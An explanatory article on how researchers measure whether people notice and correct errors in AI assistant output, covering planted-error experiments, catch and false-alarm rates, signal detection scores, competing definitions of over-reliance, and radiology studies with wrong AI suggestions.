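# Measuring whether people catch errors in AI assistance

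## What it means to catch an AI's error

AI assistants summarise documents, answer questions, write code and suggest diagnoses, and some of what they produce is wrong. How much harm a mistake does often depends on the person who decides whether to use the output. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction test how well people make that decision. They show participants AI output containing known mistakes, often planted by the researchers themselves, and record who notices them and what happens next.

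An ordinary office task illustrates most of the problem. A manager asks an AI assistant to summarise a forty-page sales report for a board meeting at noon. The summary gives revenue growth as 14 percent instead of the report's 4 percent. The rest of the summary is accurate and reads well.

Suppose an AI assistant's summary of a report gives growth as 14 percent when the report says 4. The manager who has to send the summary by noon can fail to catch or correct the error at several points. She may not notice anything odd about the figure. She may think it seems high for a slow year but send the summary anyway because noon is close. She may check the report but find a table where 14 percent is a single region's growth, and wrongly conclude that the summary is right. Even if she finds the correct figure, she still has to change the summary, and she might instead ask the assistant for a corrected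 version and forward it without checking the number again.

In most of these cases the board gets the same wrong number, but for different reasons. A warning might help a manager who suspected nothing, though it would do little for one who was already suspicious and short of time, or for one who checked the wrong table.

### From suspicion to correction

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) name these stages in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They reviewed research on hallucinations, which are plausible but inaccurate statements generated by an AI system, focusing on assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. *Skepticism* is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against at least one other source, which for code or arithmetic can be a test or the person's own working. They distinguish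 attempted from successful verification because a person can check without finding the error. *Reliance* is whether the response affects what the person decides.

None of the three guarantees another. The manager who doubted the growth figure but sent it anyway was skeptical, yet she relied on the figure without verifying it. Another manager might delete the figure because it felt off, which would keep the error from the board, but she would never learn that the figure was wrong. A researcher who looked only at the final document would count this second manager with the one who found the 4.

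On this account, skepticism can arise in two ways. Part of the response may look implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the reader knows, as when 14 percent clashes with the manager's memory of the year. Or the reader may know that certain kinds of content, such as figures, citations, medical guidance and policy terms, deserve a check however plausible they look. A manager who looks up every number would catch the error even if the figure were a believable 5 percent. Without some trigger, people seldom become skeptical. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier research on conversation, in which people rarely stopped unprompted to judge whether what they heard was true.

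People can also appear to check an AI's work without really examining it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) study people who supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software largely on its own. They distinguish surface-level checking from evaluation that bears on the task, and both of these from detecting a defect and resolving it. A person can keep prompting, scrolling and approving without examining anything that could reveal the fault, while someone who hardly touches the keyboard may be reading closely. Studies that count clicks or minutes therefore also need some evidence of what the person was looking for.

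### What researchers have recorded so far

Blanchard and colleagues tabulated eighteen studies, on subjects from medical advice to car buying, and marked whether each one examined reliance, verification or skepticism. All eighteen examined reliance. Six also examined verification, and two others also examined skepticism.

Even the two entries for skepticism are based on later behaviour. In an experiment on nutrition decisions, researchers recorded whether participants disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were. In the other study, on choosing a car, researchers recorded participants' final choice and how much they searched. Researchers mostly infer suspicion afterwards, from a change in what people accept.

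A passing doubt is harder to measure than a final answer because it leaves no trace, and asking people "does anything here look wrong?" may create the doubt that the question is supposed to measure. Asking them afterwards how they felt about the tool is a poor substitute, because participants in the car experiment found the AI search tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest observing instead whether people open a source, revise an answer or go back to the model.

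The review is small, and most of its studies concern related tasks, with few in the settings its authors care most about. It shows that there is a gap in the measurements, but not that people are unsuspicious.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In everyday speech, "trusting" an assistant can mean believing it or acting on what it says. Research on automation separates the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do.

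Reliance is behaviour, and Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or generally trust the adviser but reject a particular suggestion. The manager with the noon deadline relied on a figure she did not much trust.

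*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it doesn't lead to embarrassing stories. A manager who distrusts every summary and rewrites each one herself loses the time the assistant should have saved, and may add mistakes.

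A related term, automation bias, comes from research on aviation and healthcare and predates chatbots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as the manager does with the 14. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the sales report said the largest customer was leaving but the summary left that out, a manager who read only the summary would see nothing wrong and make an omission error.

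The European Union's AI Act also uses the term. *Article 14*, its rule on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of a tendency to rely on the output automatically.

### Why agreement reveals little

Nobody can judge an acceptance rate without knowing which of the AI's outputs were right. Suppose a company's staff accept 95 percent of the summaries their AI assistant produces. That is good news if nearly all the summaries are right, but alarming if a third contain a serious mistake.

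Knowing the right answers solves only part of the problem, because a person and an AI may reach the same answer independently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) object to counting agreement as reliance for this reason in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A manager who had misread an email and already believed that growth was 14 percent would have told the board so without any assistant. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a level of reliance only for cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

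*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when a person's initial answer differs from the AI's. If the person was right and the AI wrong, only switching to the AI's answer counts as over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is the correct use of the advice, and keeping the initial answer is a failure to use it. Researchers have not settled on this stricter definition of over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count any accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, and ten follow the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which requires an initial disagreement. Two experiments that report over-reliance may therefore have measured different things.

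More fundamentally, Guo and colleagues argue that judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right can produce contradictions. In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers a hundred yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person using it rejects six of the right answers and two of the ten wrong ones, and so scores 86. Accepting every answer would have scored 90, which suggests that the person relied on the assistant too little. Yet eight of the person's fourteen mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

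Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They compare the person's results with the AI's help to what the person alone, the AI alone and an ideally rational decision-maker would achieve. The usual scores for error-catching similarly separate a person's general readiness to reject output from their ability to tell good output from bad.

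### Why researchers plant errors

People miss errors in AI output in real life, and this has consequences. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They also cite Damien Charlotin's public database, which listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. Such records show that people miss errors even when they have a professional duty to check. They cannot be used to calculate how often people miss errors, because nobody keeps a list of the invented citations that lawyers noticed and deleted before filing.

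Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, which means deliberately putting known mistakes into the output. Because they know the truth about every item, they can count both the people who caught a mistake and those who missed it. They also control how often errors occur and what kind they are. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors to track whether people verify fluent, persuasive output, since readers of such output have trouble telling quality from correctness.

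*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a simple experiment in which participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip while an AI window showed them ready-made suggestions. Ten of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the other ten were plausible. The measure of over-reliance was the number of impossible suggestions a participant submitted. This measure depends on sorting the suggestions correctly, and the impossible list included tightening loose screws, which a stiff paperclip might be able to do.

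Experiments on catching AI errors also need to include correct output, because a person who rejects everything will catch every planted error but be useless as a checker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, included projects with and without errors, so the researchers could record both missed errors and needless doubt about correct drafts.

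The remaining comparison is with people who have no AI. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts, or no alerts. Prescribers also make mistakes unaided, so the system may not have caused a mistake it failed to flag. Researchers need the no-alert condition to tell how many of the missed errors the incorrect alerts added.

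### Choices that shape the result

Some researchers prefer natural errors, which the AI made by itself and which they identify afterwards by checking its output against a trusted answer. These are the mistakes that users actually encounter, but researchers can't control how often the model makes them, and finding them takes work. Planting errors gives researchers more control but is less realistic, since a paperclip helper that is wrong half the time gives users reasons for suspicion that a mostly reliable assistant does not. Researchers may also simulate the whole assistant, as seven of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did, while fifteen used a real AI system.

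Whether participants answer before they see the AI's output matters just as much. Twenty of those 22 studies had people commit to an answer first, and four showed the advice at once, with some using both arrangements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered thirty reasoning questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those again. Collecting an answer first lets researchers see who changed their mind. It also makes people think the problem through before they see the AI's output, which many users never do. For some tasks, asking for an answer first makes little sense. The manager could form her own view of the sales report only by reading all forty pages, which is the work she asked the assistant to do. Studies of such tasks have to use a comparison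 group without AI instead.

If researchers tell participants that errors are coming, participants go looking for them, and the experiment measures how well people search once suspicious. Saying nothing is closer to ordinary use but involves some deception. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that some deception was necessary and gave them a full explanation at the end. A general notice that an AI can make mistakes falls between the two. According to Blanchard and colleagues, such notices have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, so reading one probably doesn't make participants much more alert, unlike being told that this particular batch contains errors.

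The rules of the task also determine which stages a researcher can observe. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources such as Google or textbooks, which kept those sources from affecting the comparison between assistants. As a result, their experiment can measure reliance but not whether people would have looked something up.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 88 that described their payment, 47 combined a base sum with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a flat sum. A crowd worker judging an imaginary loan or diagnosis has nothing at stake except the fee, so the payment has to substitute for the real stakes, but a flat fee rewards finishing quickly. Incentives can also make a score hard to interpret. Participants in the paperclip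 experiment were told that they could copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so someone who knew that a paperclip cannot slice bread had no reason to leave that suggestion off the list.

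## How error-catching is scored

Scoring error-catching requires up to four facts about each item: the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the right answer. Researchers combine these facts in different ways, so the same person can seem careful on one score and careless on another.

In an invented example, a clerk decides whether each of 100 expense claims meets company rules, answering yes or no. She then sees an AI assistant's answer to each claim and may change her own. The AI is right on 70 claims and wrong on 30.

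| | Clerk first right | Clerk first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70 claims) | 45 claims: keeps all 45 right answers | 25 claims: switches to the right answer on 18, keeps 7 wrong answers |
| AI wrong (30 claims) | 20 claims: keeps 12 right answers, switches to the wrong answer on 8 | 10 claims: keeps all 10 wrong answers |

Each claim has only two possible answers, so the clerk and the AI agree from the start whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens on 55 claims, and we assume in this example that she keeps those answers.

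### Accuracy and agreement

Working alone, the clerk gets 45 + 20 = 65 of the 100 claims right, and the AI alone gets 70. With the AI's help she gets 45 + 18 + 12 = 75 right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so the clerk's reliance is appropriate by their definition.

A more stubborn colleague with the same first answers could also score 75. He keeps all 20 of his right answers when the AI is wrong, but switches on only 10 of the 25 claims where the AI could have corrected him, so he ends with 45 + 10 + 20 = 75. He catches more of the AI's mistakes than she does, but accepts fewer of its corrections. A company that loses a lot of money on each missed error would prefer him, but it couldn't tell the two apart from their accuracy.

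The clerk's final answer matches the AI's on 81 of 100 claims. The AI is right on 63 of those and wrong on 18. The clerk had already reached the same answer by herself on 55 of the 81, so the AI changed her mind on only 26.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The most direct scores divide the AI's answers into wrong and right ones and count how many of each the person rejects.

Catch rate = wrong AI answers rejected ÷ all wrong AI answers = 12 ÷ 30 = 40 percent

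False-alarm rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers = 7 ÷ 70 = 10 percent

If a clerk reviewed 100 AI answers, 30 of them wrong, and rejected them all, she would have a perfect catch rate but only 30 percent accuracy, because she would also have rejected the 70 right answers.

Longer outputs, such as summaries, need to be scored in units smaller than the whole text. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on job tests in which candidates may use AI, scores each statement separately. A candidate scores a hit by correcting an unsupported statement and a false alarm by changing a true one. Because counting only hits would favor candidates who are suspicious of everything, the paper recommends including true but surprising statements along with the errors.

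Both rates also fail to separate deference from ignorance. The clerk failed to reject 18 wrong answers, but on 10 of them she had made the same mistake before she saw the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that use only the claims on which the person and the AI first disagreed.

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent

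Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 18 ÷ 25 = 72 percent

They leave out the other cases partly because they see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a right answer and one that repeats a mistake the person would have made anyway. This excludes more than half of the clerk's claims, including the 10 shared mistakes, which cost the company as much as any other mistakes. It also means that people with different knowledge are scored on different items. An expert who is seldom wrong leaves very few cases for calculating relative AI reliance.

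Either score is easy to misread on its own. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who got advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance in the same group was 30 percent, so when the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their own answer about 70 percent of the time. They kept their answers almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, which looks more like stubbornness than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

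*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes this comparison a formal condition for useful human correction. When the person and the AI disagree, the final answer should follow the person more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The hotel reviewers barely meet this condition, while the clerk meets it comfortably, keeping her own answer in 60 percent of disagreements where the AI is wrong and 28 percent of those where it is right.

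A single score that combines accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice can hide which of the two changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. From the combined score alone, a reader might think the explanations had helped people catch errors.

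Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based on the case's features, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. This could happen simply because people became more willing to accept whatever the AI proposed.

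### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, can separate a person's readiness to reject answers from her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. In this theory, the person finds each AI answer more or less suspicious and rejects it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so each group is drawn as a bell curve along a scale of suspicion. If the person can spot errors at all, the curve for wrong answers is further up the scale.

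Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

Researchers cannot observe suspicion, but they can work out both quantities from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They use the normal quantile function, z, which turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) = 0. Forty percent lies below the point −0.25, and ten percent lies below −1.28. For the clerk this gives:

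d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.28) = 0.77

The subtraction gives the distance between the centres of the two curves. The clerk rejects 10 percent of right answers, so her threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for right answers. She rejects 40 percent of wrong answers, so the same threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for wrong answers. The centres are therefore 1.03 standard deviations apart, which is her d′. Someone with no ability to spot errors would reject right and wrong answers equally often and have a d′ of zero, whether he rejected 5 percent of answers or 95 percent.

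*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models and explains that a positive c means a conservative threshold. The clerk rejects an answer only when she is quite suspicious of it. Suppose she lowers her criterion to zero after reading a stern memo, though her judgement is no better than before. She would catch about 70 percent of the errors instead of 40, but she would also reject about 30 percent of the right answers, and her accuracy would fall from 75 to 70 percent.

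The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = ln[(share of right outputs × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share of wrong outputs × cost of a missed error)] ÷ d′

If both mistakes are equally bad, the clerk's best criterion is ln(70 ÷ 30) ÷ 1.03, or about 0.82. Hers is 0.77, which is already very close. Over-reliance here means rejecting too rarely given how bad each mistake is, and a low catch rate does not prove it. The clerk misses 60 percent of the errors, but being more suspicious would hardly improve her accuracy.

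How far to trust a published d′ depends partly on the treatment of perfect scores. A short test may contain only five errors, and a participant who catches all five has a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92 percent.

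The formula also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. This may be false when planted errors range from absurd to nearly invisible, because wrong answers would then vary more than right ones in how suspicious they look. Researchers cannot detect this problem from a single pair of rates, so they have to measure people at several levels of readiness to reject, for instance by collecting confidence ratings.

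Studies do not always calculate d′ from the same cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and counts accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The clerk's hit rate becomes 18 ÷ 25 and her false-alarm rate 8 ÷ 20. Her d′ drops from 1.03 to 0.84, even though her behaviour is the same, because the calculation leaves out the 45 cases where she and the AI both had the right answer from the start.

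### When errors are rare

In the example, three in ten of the AI's answers are wrong. Many experiments use similar or higher error rates, because researchers who plant few errors learn little about how people catch them. Ordinary assistants may be wrong much less often.

Suppose the clerk switches to a better assistant that is wrong on only 2 percent of claims, and her catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 claims, the AI gets 20 wrong, and she catches 8 of them. She also rejects 98 of the 980 right answers, or 10 percent. Her final accuracy is (8 + 882) ÷ 1,000, or 89 percent, while the AI alone would have scored 98 percent. Only 8 of her 106 rejections, about 7.5 percent, are justified.

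| How the person treats the AI's answers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if 30% are wrong | Accuracy if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| The clerk | 40% | 10% | 75% | 89% |
| The clerk after the memo (c = 0) | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 30% | 2% |

The clerk's d′, which measures her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is 1.03 in both jobs. Yet she improves the first assistant's work and makes the second's worse. A good d′ in an experiment therefore doesn't guarantee that a human checker will help in a workplace where errors are rare.

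Compared with accepting everything, the clerk catches 8 errors but makes 98 needless rejections. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about twelve times as much harm as a needless rejection. This is plausible when the clerk is checking drug doses, but hard to believe for taxi receipts.

The usefulness of a person's suspicion also depends on what rejecting an answer means. On a yes/no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one, so every false alarm becomes a mistake. In most real work, a suspicious person can look something up first. If the clerk opened the receipts for all 106 claims she doubted, and read them correctly, she would find 8 errors, or about one for every 13 checks. Opening receipts at random would take 50 checks per error, so her suspicion would help her choose where to look, even though it is wrong more than nine times out of ten.

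The calculation assumes that people's rates of catches and false alarms stay the same when errors become rarer. People may well become less watchful, which would lower both rates.

### How many cases a test needs

Scores from short tests are imprecise. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose that organisations test their own staff, and they calculate how precise d′ would be. If checkers detect half the errors and raise false alarms on 5 percent of clean cases, a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 clean ones gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25. The true value could easily be half a point above or below the estimate.

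A test of that size can distinguish these checkers, whose d′ is about 1.6, from checkers with a d′ of about 2.9, who catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. It would probably not detect a modest decline in skill between tests.

Adding clean cases makes the score more precise, even if the number of errors stays the same. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 errors, Gan and Gan put the standard error at 0.16. When false alarms are uncommon, a test with few clean cases records only a handful of them, and most of the uncertainty in the score comes from that small count. Extra clean cases also bring the share of errors closer to that of ordinary work, though they make the test longer.

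The clerk's test is smaller, with 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones. By the same method, her d′ of 1.03 has a standard error of about 0.31, so her true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4, which means she barely notices errors, to 1.6, which would make her a fairly good checker. Experiments usually deal with this uncertainty by averaging over hundreds of participants. This gives a fairly good estimate of the group's performance from a few items each, but very little information about any individual. The few errors planted in an experiment may also be unusually easy or hard to catch, and recruiting more people doesn't fix that.

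### Competing definitions of over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis name the competing definitions in the 22 studies they reviewed. In the "traditional" view, accepting any wrong answer from the AI is over-reliance. In the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues take, it counts only if the person initially disagreed with the AI. Two studies take a third, "dominance" view, in which researchers classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

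Researchers use conflicting terms for the same behavior. When someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, although over-reliance is by definition a fault in most of this literature.

The clerk's over-reliance score also depends on the denominator. The traditional measure divides the 18 wrong answers she accepted by all 30 wrong answers, which gives 60 percent. If only the 20 cases in which she began with the right answer count, she gave up that answer in 8 of them, or 40 percent. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list in their appendix divides the same 8 by all 45 initial disagreements, which gives 18 percent. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires knowing each study's denominator.

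The choice of participants also limits these results. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. More than half of the errors the clerk let through were ones she had made herself. A novice would share even more of the AI's mistakes, so a low catch rate among novices may come largely from not knowing the subject, and it is weak evidence that experts would defer to the AI as often. Experts might also defer for different reasons, such as long experience with a system that is usually right.

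Nearly all these metrics come from tasks that have a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis point out that tasks involving generated text often have neither. A manager who rewrites half of an AI summary has accepted some of it and rejected the rest, and two competent readers might disagree about which changes were corrections.

### What the participant could have known

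The scores described so far all compare people's decisions with an answer key those people did not have. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object to treating every mismatch as a flaw in the person. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. By the same reasoning, following an AI's wrong answer is a mistake in judgement only if the information available to the person favoured rejecting it.

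One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed. Participants learn that it is 80 percent accurate and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but nobody tells them exactly what "confidence" means or how often flights are delayed. The researchers find that participants who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

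Without the delay rate, participants can't tell whether to believe a predicted delay. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80 percent of its predicted delays will be correct. If only one in ten is late, about 31 percent will be correct, because false warnings about the many punctual flights outnumber correct warnings about the few late ones. Participants should believe a predicted delay in the first case and doubt it in the second.

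The hotel-review experiment has a similar difficulty. The AI was 86 percent accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues selected 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. They gave participants no specific figure for its accuracy. Participants who saw no explanations scored 55.5 percent on their own and 53.9 percent after the advice, so on average they would have done slightly better to ignore it. Yet when scored against the answer key, the same group showed severe under-reliance, because they kept most of the wrong first answers that the AI's advice would have corrected.

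Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best response, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Twenty-five of the 39 analysed decisions by a different rule from the one used to reward participants.

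Hullman and colleagues argue that people in real life have their own goals and experience, while participants in an experiment have to guess what the researcher wants, and different participants guess differently. This is their reply to the possible objection that real life is vague too, and that people outside the laboratory rarely know an assistant's exact error rate.

Their objection means that researchers can't infer from an uninformative experiment that the participants reasoned badly. A randomised experiment can still show that an assistant raised or lowered accuracy, and a catch rate still shows a hospital how many wrong suggestions get past its doctors. Those suggestions harm patients whether or not the doctors could have known better.

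To support that stronger conclusion, an experiment has to tell participants what they can choose, how it will score their choices and enough about the AI's reliability to identify the best choice. Researchers can supply the last of these in several ways:

- They can show a well-calibrated probability that each particular output is wrong.
- They can let participants study a representative set of outputs with the right answers before the test begins.
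- They can reveal the right answer after each item, provided there are enough items to learn from and the analysis allows for that learning.

Planted-error tests can also include the evidence against an error in the task. If the AI misstates sales growth, a manager who has the sales report on her desk can find out that it was 4 percent. Missing the error is then a real failure, unless checking would have taken more time than the error justified. A fair test would have to put a value on that time.

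Most of these designs create a problem, because participants who know that 30 percent of outputs are wrong will look for errors. Letting participants learn how reliable the AI is through feedback is a reasonable compromise, but many users of real assistants get little feedback.

When researchers have participants' first answers, they can also calculate how much better participants could have done. Guo and colleagues treat each final decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. Their baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall. For the clerk, that is the AI, which scores 70. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best choice each time. The clerk would score 90 if she resolved every disagreement correctly, since only the 10 mistakes she shares with the AI would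 remain. That is an upper limit on her benchmark, because some of the AI's errors may give no sign that anything is wrong.

Guo and colleagues then ask what an ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did. The AI was right in 25 of the 45 disagreements, and the clerk sided with it in 26. An ideal decision-maker held to 26 would make just one mistake and score 89. The clerk scored 75, which is 15 points below the upper limit of 90. The clerk lost one of those points by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and the other 14 by following it on the wrong claims (discrimination loss).

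They found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on it too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Their performance suffered mainly because they followed it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference.

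## Clinicians given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of what appeared to be a new AI product but was simulated by the researchers. Many researchers who write about automation bias in medicine cite this experiment.

For each image, the radiologist picked a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the findings look. The lowest categories mean benign findings, and the highest suggest cancer. A category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis, as the Radiological Society of North America noted in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

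The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the correct suggestions came first to make the system credible. A radiologist who saw a blatant mistake on the second image might have ignored the system from then on, and the experiment would have measured the effect of a bad first impression.

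The first ten suggestions, all correct, also misled the radiologists about how often the system would be wrong later. A system that is right 70 percent of the time, as this one was on the last 40 images, would get its first ten suggestions all correct less than 3 times in 100. Radiologists who agreed with those ten therefore had good reason to expect few errors. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, following some of the later wrong suggestions doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, although they could see the mammogram themselves.

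| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so those cases alone would hardly distinguish the least experienced from the most experienced. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did much better than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but even they chose the correct category less than half the time.

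The 60-percentage-point gap in the first row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have scored alone. If the inexperienced group would have scored 65 percent unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 45 points and right ones raised it by 15. If they would have scored 50 percent, each effect was about 30 points.

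The last column also isn't a catch rate, because with several categories to choose from, people can reject a wrong suggestion without correcting it. For example, if the right answer is category 2 and the suggestion is 4, a radiologist who chooses 3 has rejected the suggestion but still made a mistake.

The direction of a mistake also matters. A category that is too high can send a healthy woman for tests she doesn't need, while one that is too low can delay treatment for cancer, yet a simple accuracy score counts both mistakes equally. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow it. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

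Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but a poor guide to how often it does so in routine screening. The simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be how doctors respond to any advice when they are unsure.

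### How far experience protects

In a newer simulation, senior trainees resisted wrong suggestions almost entirely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists reviewed them and set the right answers. The residents saw written reports of the findings instead of images, along with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation.

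Each case had two versions. In one, the estimate agreed with the radiologists' judgement. In the other, it differed from the first estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points, enough to put the case in a different risk group. Each resident saw only one version of each case and chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3 percent of the time with correct estimates and 45.3 percent with wrong ones. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent. The junior residents' accuracy fell most on malignant cases, from 92 percent with correct estimates to 48 percent with falsely low ones. These two percentages are based on only 25 answers each, from ten junior residents and five malignant cases, so the drop was from 23 correct answers to 12.

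The format probably helped these trainees resist wrong suggestions so much better than radiologists with 15 years' experience. A written report that describes a suspicious mass already contains the evidence against a low estimate, while someone reading a mammogram has to see the mass first. The wrong estimates were also far off, and the residents had not first seen a run of correct ones that could reassure them. Experience may protect people mainly when they can form a firm view of the case themselves. The senior residents had also all completed a rotation in breast radiology, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of that rotation from that of their extra years.

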